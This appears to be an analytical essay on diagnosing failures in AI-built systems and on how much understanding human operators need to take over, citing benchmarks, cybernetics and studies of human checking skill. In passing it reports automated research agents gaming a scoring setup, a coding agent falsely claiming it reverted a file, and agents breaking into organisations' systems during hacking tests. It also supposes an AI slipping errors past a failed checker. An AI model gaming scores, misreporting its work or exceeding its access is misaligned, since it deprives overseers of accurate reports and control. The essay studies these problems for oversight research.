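An AI-built system may fail because one of its agents made a bad decision hundreds of steps earlier. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a method can identify which agent in a group caused a failure and at which step. At launch, the best method identified the right agent about half the time and the right step about one time in seven. TRAIL, from the same year, tests how well a model can find and classify every error in a long record of an agent's work.

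*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a more recent benchmark, points out that earlier tests often included only what the agents produced, not the instructions and context they received. Providing the full record improved accuracy by up to 76%. Companies can prepare for takeover by keeping such records before anything fails. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of 385 faults, similarly found that weak error handling and limited logging often made simple mistakes hard to diagnose.

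It can also be unclear which step to blame. Suppose one agent gives a vague instruction, a second misreads it and a third approves the result. Correcting any one of these mistakes might have prevented the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore collects several expert views of each failure and the reasoning behind each view, instead of assuming only one answer is correct.

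*LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs in which nobody planted the fault. Human reviewers marked the earliest decisive mistake in each. In one coding task, that mistake came at step 76, when the agent misjudged how a forum program used its database. Knowing this could be enough to correct the code, but it doesn't show what in the agent's training made the mistake likely, or whether the agent will repeat it in another program.

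### Reducing a behaviour without explaining it

AI agents can also change a model's behaviour without finding its cause. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and following disguised harmful requests.

For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They received a survey of published methods, a definition of the behaviour, the names of the benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but no test questions. An agent could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, submit it for scoring, read the other agents' results and try again. The rules prohibited the agents from using benchmark data or training the model on a stronger model's answers.

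Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. A model that starts at 40% and reaches 70% has closed half the gap. They combined results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalises unevenness. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

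For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods in simulated conversations and on larger models, where most of the gains persisted.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the human ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, and chance moved their scores by a standard deviation of 2 points, the top-scoring one would appear about 5 points better than it was.

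The agents achieved these results without needing to find out why a model lied or flattered people. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. This may work regardless of what caused the flattery, just as restarting from a checkpoint fixes many hardware failures regardless of their cause.

Removing the symptom may be enough if the tests cover the situations that matter. But if nobody knows the cause, it is hard to predict when the behaviour will return. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new and has no benchmark, which is when people would most need help.

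Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty after its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In its assessment, it could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models and hypothesised that changes to their training were responsible. It has some evidence for this, but the decrease alone would not show which change helped or whether the tests missed other forms of the problem.

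### Shared errors and false explanations

An AI system that diagnoses another may have learned from similar data and so have the same blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run safety research could contain systematic errors that both agents and people miss. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

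Suppose one AI system gives a false explanation in 10% of cases, and a second system that reviews it accepts 10% of false explanations. If their errors are unrelated, a false explanation gets through in 1% of cases. If shared training makes the reviewer accept half of the first system's false explanations, the figure is 5%. If the reviewer accepts all of them, the figure is 10%, the same as without review.

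Chen and colleagues' check for cheating is open to this problem. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and others disguised training data or plans that broke the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, approved their code and reviewed the suspicious attempts, so the count would leave out any kind of cheating it does not recognise.

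Having a model from a different company review a failure may help less than people expect. Lu and colleagues found that the mix of mistakes differed less between models within one framework than between frameworks. A second opinion is probably more independent if the reviewer also uses different tools and collects its own evidence.

A false explanation can be harder to deal with than none. Ghosh and colleagues point out that engineers keep investigating an unsolved case, whereas a plausible but unsupported answer can send them in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues found that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 had misread what the records meant in 86% of its failed runs. In 42%, it had trusted the most prominent anomaly too much, which could lead it to blame a service that was only affected by a fault elsewhere. In 30%, it had treated silence or missing data as a sign of health.

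Correct answers can also come from poor reasoning. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) examines cases in which an agent named the right component and cause after collecting incomplete evidence. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of successful attempts, depending on the model, reached a correct repair through a chaotic or unverified process. An agent that guesses well on common faults could build a good record and then fail on a novel fault.

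### Speed, accuracy and confidence

At Meta, incidents in which engineers used Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%) and about 15% less engineering effort. Ghosh and colleagues did not assign incidents at random, so the teams using Diviner may have had easier incidents, more staff or better monitoring. In groups that had not added their own expert knowledge to the system, the time fell by only about 0–10%.

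Ghosh and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on past incidents. Giving Claude the Diviner framework raised its score for finding the exact cause by 11 percentage points and cut its average running time by 52%. This comparison is better evidence that the framework improves the agent, but no engineers took part in it.

Shorter outages are a benefit, but neither result shows whether engineers diagnose more accurately with the agent's help, because they can sometimes restore a service without finding the cause.

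A better experiment would randomly assign which engineers see the agent's diagnosis, then ask all of them for their own diagnosis and how confident they are in it. It should include cases where the agent is wrong. If engineers became equally confident after right and wrong answers, the agent's diagnoses would be raising their confidence without helping them judge whether the agent was right. This is worth testing because, in the air traffic experiment, participants who were better at identifying the faulty aircraft did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. The experiment should also run long enough to show whether relying on the agent causes deskilling.

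### Checking a proposed cause

People may be able to check a proposed cause that they could not have found themselves. In the circuit, an engineer who could not work out the conflicts could still test the claim that M1 is faulty by measuring its output. In the SmolLM3 run, comparing the seeds on two chips would have taken much less effort than working out that the seeds might matter.

Having an AI agent propose a cause could save a lot of time even if the agent is often wrong. Suppose an engineer takes 60 minutes to find a cause alone and 10 minutes to check a proposed one. If the agent is right 45% of the time, checking its answer first takes an average of 10 + 0.55 × 60 = 43 minutes. This approach saves time whenever the check takes less than 27 minutes. But if the engineer wrongly accepts one in five false proposals, 11% of incidents will end with the wrong diagnosis.

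Checks can also be automated. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system for AI workloads on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system cut average verification time by 63.4% compared with running the steps in sequence.

Finding an explanation convincing is not an adequate check. Gopal and Krishnan gave an AI system the correct cause of each failure and asked it to find supporting evidence. They warned that a model given the answer can build a chain of evidence that the data alone would not have singled out. An engineer who starts from an agent's answer faces the same risk, with the added problem that the answer may be false.

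The check must distinguish the proposed cause from other possible causes. In the outage caused by backups, measuring network traffic did this. Finding more memcache errors would not have done so, because an overloaded network would have produced them too. Someone who doesn't know which other causes are plausible may not see that a check is uninformative.

The engineer also needs evidence that does not come only from the agent. When a coding agent falsely reported that it had reverted a file, the developer could have compared the file with a saved copy. This takes little knowledge of the code, but it requires access to a trustworthy copy.

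For some failures, checking a proposed cause is almost as hard as finding it. If a fault appears only in very large models, testing the explanation may require another large training run. If an AI agent's diagnosis is that certain training examples taught a model to flatter people, engineers could retrain the model without those examples. But models trained on the same data can differ by chance, so engineers might have to train several with the examples and several without.

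## How much understanding each kind of intervention needs

How much a person needs to understand to take over depends partly on what they are trying to do. People who cannot confirm a diagnosis can often still act. Anthropic rolled back a change to Sonnet 4 without knowing whether the compiler bug was present there, and Bluesky's engineers restored their service before they found the oversized requests.

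### From stopping to redesigning

The table orders six interventions roughly by how much a person has to know.

| Intervention | What the person must know | How it fails without that knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the system | That the problem is serious, and whether stopping is safe | They stop too late, or the stop does harm |
| Roll it back | When the fault began, and what else has changed since | The saved state already contains the fault, or conflicts with newer parts |
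| Isolate or replace a part | Which part is involved, and what depends on it | The fault remains, or healthy parts fail too |
| Run in a reduced mode | Which functions the fault can still affect | The fault continues through a function left on |
| Repair the cause | What produces the failure, and what else could | The symptom disappears and later returns |
| Redesign the system | Why the design allowed the failure, and what each part was for | The new design removes a protection nobody knew about |

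OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue in June because they did not realise how serious the agents' behaviour was. In July the tests resumed in a kind of reduced mode, with one route out closed, but this failed because staff did not know what other routes the agents could find. Redesign can be dangerous too, as when Anthropic removed an old workaround that had also been hiding a second bug.

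To roll back a system, people need to know when the fault began but not necessarily what it is. Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a fault enters at step 60,000, and engineers notice poor results at step 100,000. Returning to step 90,000 would keep the fault, and returning to step 30,000 would discard 30,000 good steps. If the engineers have a test that distinguishes healthy checkpoints from damaged ones, they can halve the range each time and find the last good checkpoint in at most seven tests. But designing that test may take a lot of knowledge, especially if the fault only slows learning.

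The order is not strict. Stopping a reactor safely takes more knowledge than repairing many simple faults. Marin's engineers also replaced part of a model's attention without a settled explanation of why it was unstable.

### When a novel failure requires a deep model

These cases support the claim that a person has to find the cause of a failure only if different plausible causes call for different actions. This claim is weaker than what Rasmussen's framework implies, which is that people must reason from a model of the system when no rule matches the failure. When a training run's loss jumps, for example, engineers can pause the run whether the cause is bad data or a faulty chip. The crew at Three Mile Island had no single response that would work for every plausible cause.

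Even when an action works for many causes of failure, someone has to understand the action itself. At Knight Capital, restoring old software spread the failure to seven more servers, although doing so looks like a safe response to almost any outage. Designers can work out some of an action's side effects in advance, even for a fault they have not imagined, because the effects depend partly on what the action changes.

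### The law of requisite variety

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, provides a more general argument for system models. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby imagined a table in which a disturbance determines the row, a regulator selects the column in response, and the cell gives the outcome. No outcome appears twice in the same column.

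His example has nine rows and three columns. Each outcome can appear at most three times, once per column, so the nine disturbances must produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes however well the regulator plays. With *r* rows and *c* columns, the minimum is *r*/*c*. If *V* is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

Under the law of requisite variety, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniform negatives. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, also accounts for buffering, which reduces variation in the outcome by absorbing some disturbances before anyone responds. For example, a large tank of water buffers temperature changes because it warms and cools slowly.

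Vicente and Rasmussen concluded from the law of requisite variety that nobody can design away the complexity of a process, so the designer, the machine or the operator must deal with it. But the law concerns only the number of available responses, so an operator who had memorised a thousand responses could satisfy it as well as one who understood the plant.

Ashby's law also has an exception for cases where one response produces the same outcome for several disturbances. He set these cases aside because they can make the regulator's task too easy. Pausing a training run is close to such a response, since most faults then lead to a stopped run with a saved checkpoint. Designers who build in an action like this reduce the number of faults an operator has to tell apart. The exception no longer holds if the fault has already damaged the checkpoint, or if an AI agent has already broken into another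 company's systems.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that regulation requires a model. In their set-up, the system is in a state *S*, the regulator takes an action *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, *H*(*Z*), which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more varied. They proved that the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy always takes the same action in the same state, so it follows a mapping from *S* to *R*.

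The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best regulator responds to one state sometimes with an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes with one that leads to outcome B. If A occurs 60% of the time overall and B 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Choosing the first action more often in that state might change the split to 70% and 30%, which lowers the entropy to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator was not the best. All the actions the best regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the entropy.

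Conant and Ashby called the regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". A fixed list that pairs states with actions meets this definition. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20°C and off above it has such a list, and so does an operator following a procedure from memory. The theorem therefore requires no more than Rasmussen's rule-based performance, and does not show that a person needs to understand cause and effect. Low entropy in the outcomes also does not mean that they are good, because an operator who caused the same accident every time would produce low entropy too.

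*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a post by the researcher John Wentworth, adds that a regulator could just output the system's state and still count as a model. The original proof also assumes that the regulator can see the state perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on world models, says the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

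A separate result, the internal model principle, uses a stricter idea of a model. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller can regulate perfectly against a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. But the engineer has to specify the class in advance, which is impossible for a failure nobody anticipated.

### Wentworth's version

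Wentworth first dropped the assumption of perfect information, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends that version to outcomes with some randomness. Wentworth then looked for conditions under which a regulator must store a model. His regulator receives some data and keeps a summary of it. Later information determines which decision the regulator faces, and it must decide using only that information and the summary.

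He gives four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. Information arrives in stages, so it has to remember something.
3. Memory is costly, so it stores as little as it can.
4. The possible decisions are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them.

The summary must then contain exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first data. If two sets of data implied different probabilities but had the same summary, the regulator would get some later decision wrong. Using different summaries for data that implied the same probabilities would waste memory.

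A shift handover works in a similar way. The outgoing operator can leave a note with just the answer if the next operator will face only one decision, but the note has to describe the state of the plant if the next operator could face many. This is a better argument than the original theorem for keeping track of a system before a takeover. However, it takes the set of possible decisions as given, and a belief about the system's current state need not include how the system would respond if its structure changed.

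### Disturbances outside the known set

The case for causal knowledge is stronger when people face changes they have never practised. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A causal model predicts what will happen if something forces one variable to change, not just which values usually occur together. At Three Mile Island, for example, an operator had to treat the pressurizer level as an effect with more than one possible cause to read it correctly.

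Richens and Everitt imagined asking an agent for its best decision under many combinations of changes and recording where its decision switches. They could use these switching points to reconstruct which variables affect which, and how strongly. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the errors in the reconstructed model grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment. This suits diagnosis, which is a judgement about the system, better than the actions that follow it. The proof also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, so it does not cover a case where stopping is always best. It starts with an agent that decides well under each specified change, whereas someone facing a novel failure first has to discover what has changed. The main theorems cover changes to individual variables,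 not new connections between them, such as those created by the stray solder that Davis studied.

Within these limits, the theorem supports Rasmussen. People who must diagnose many unfamiliar faults need causal knowledge if the right answer depends on the cause, but the proof does not require one person to hold all of it.

### Who should hold the understanding

An organisation could try to give every operator a deep understanding of the system. Whoever is on duty could then start diagnosing at once, which matters when time is short, and the organisation would lose less expertise when someone left. But the operators would have to share the available practice. If a company has ten unfamiliar faults a year and 50 operators take turns diagnosing them, each gets one every five years. Drills can provide the missing practice, but their cost grows with the number of people.

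A small group of specialists would get far more practice. Five engineers sharing the same ten faults would each diagnose two a year, and they could learn details that a generalist would not, as the compiler engineers in the Claude case had. But the company has to reach them in time. If its only specialist is available 80% of the time, one failure in five begins when nobody who understands the system is available. A second specialist, also available 80% of the time and independently of the first, reduces this to one in 25.

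No one on a team has to understand the whole system if the members' partial models overlap. This is an advantage if Woods' theorem is right that no individual can model a large system accurately. The overlap also helps members notice when their models conflict. But the team has to coordinate. If a diagnosis needs three people with different knowledge, and each is independently available 90% of the time, all three are available 73% of the time. A team can also share a blind spot, as the engineers in the Logstash case did.

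The organisation could instead give up on human diagnosis and only make sure that people can stop the system. Staff can learn to do this quickly, without keeping up with an AI-built pipeline that changes every week. But they can't tell from stopping the system whether it is safe to restart. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests only days before the attack on Hugging Face. If nobody understands the system, then after a serious failure the organisation has to abandon it, restart it without knowing the risk, or accept an AI system's explanation without being able to judge it.

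If people can pause a training run with little loss, it seems best to let anyone on call stop it and to have a team with overlapping knowledge decide whether to restart it. When a system has no safe stop, the people on duty need to understand it better, because they may have to act before the rest of the team arrives.

### A protocol for deciding which roles to keep

An organisation that wants to preserve this knowledge has to decide which people should keep doing the work. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI lab of the bank Santander, proposes a protocol for this. It first checks that automating a role is expected to bring a net benefit of at least 15%, then scores the role from 0 to 1 on four risks, in order: loss of tacit knowledge (judgement that people gain from experience and cannot fully write down), loss of resilience, regulatory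 exposure and loss of trust.

The tacit-knowledge score, for example, is 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality. If either of the first two risks scores 0.70 or more, the human role stays. If regulatory risk reaches 0.70, AI does the work under human supervision, and if trust risk reaches 0.70, AI assists while a person decides. A role that scores below 0.70 on every risk still gets human supervision if its weighted average reaches 0.60.

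Rodríguez Arias and colleagues applied the protocol to four invented role profiles, each with a 50% saving from automation. It recommended automating invoice entry, using AI to assist with coaching managers, and keeping people in the other two roles. Senior architecture reviews, with a tacit-knowledge score of 0.80, kept people because a handful of people held the necessary knowledge and the documentation was out of date. Incident triage, the first assessment of a production failure, had a resilience score of 0.82. It had no manual fallback, and five automated systems depended on it.

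Experts at the lab chose the weights and thresholds, and a study comparing the protocol with real outcomes had no results yet. One part of the scoring also seems backwards for takeover. If the people in a role already detect novel threats, the role's resilience risk falls by about 0.17, enough to move a score of 0.82 below the threshold. The protocol could therefore recommend automating a role because the people in it are good at detecting novel threats.

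The protocol also warns when automated tasks take up at least 80% of the time in a process, but cancels the warning if regulations require a person at any step. In a loan process with five equally long steps, a requirement that a person supervise underwriting cancels the warning, although the supervisor may know nothing about the other four steps. The protocol helps decide where to keep people, but it does not test whether they can check the automated work or diagnose its failures.

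### A model of human checking ability

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how much ability people keep when an automated checker does most of the reviewing. They measure ability by a standard index from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of false alarms)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. In the model, *d′* squared is the sum of contributions from people, the checker and basic evidence. Reviewers who catch 50% of errors with 5% false alarms have a *d′* of 1.645, which is 2.71 when squared. Of this, 0.25 comes from basic evidence and 2.46 from their expertise. To catch 90% at the same false alarm rate, they would need their expertise to contribute 8.31, about 3.4 times as much.

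A better checker makes extra expertise less valuable while the checker works. By this formula, adding one unit of expertise raises detection from about 47% to 59% with the weakest checker in the illustration, but only from about 99.1% to 99.4% with the strongest. An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the harm from missed errors will therefore practise less as its checker improves, even if it foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm itself.

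| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation with invented parameters, including a loss of 15% of expertise per period, and Gan and Gan assume that retraining starts as soon as the checker fails. In the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best checker misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. An AI system that deliberately introduced errors just as the checker failed could therefore get many more of them through than the long-run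 average suggests.

Gan and Gan also calculate how large a reserve of expertise an organisation needs if retraining takes time. An organisation that needs a level of 1, loses 10% per period and gets no benefit from new training for four periods must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, to stay at 1 through the fourth. It can need less if it accepts more false alarms. With the best checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5% to 50.6%. If the organisation can safely suspend the service or has another good checker, it may need no human reserve.

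Gan and Gan's model covers checking but not diagnosis. It assumes that the organisation has specified the type of error and recognised that the checker has failed, and they state that it does not establish protection against unknown failure modes. They suggest measuring reviewers' ability by planting known errors, which shows only how well people find errors of those types. Someone diagnosing a novel failure does not know in advance what type of error to look for, and often has to explain the failure as well as detect it.

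The reserve calculation could be adapted to diagnosis, because it needs only a required level of ability, a rate of loss and a training delay. An organisation could measure ability as the share of unfamiliar faults its staff diagnose in time. It would then have to find out how fast that share falls without practice, since the share may not fall by the same fraction in every period.
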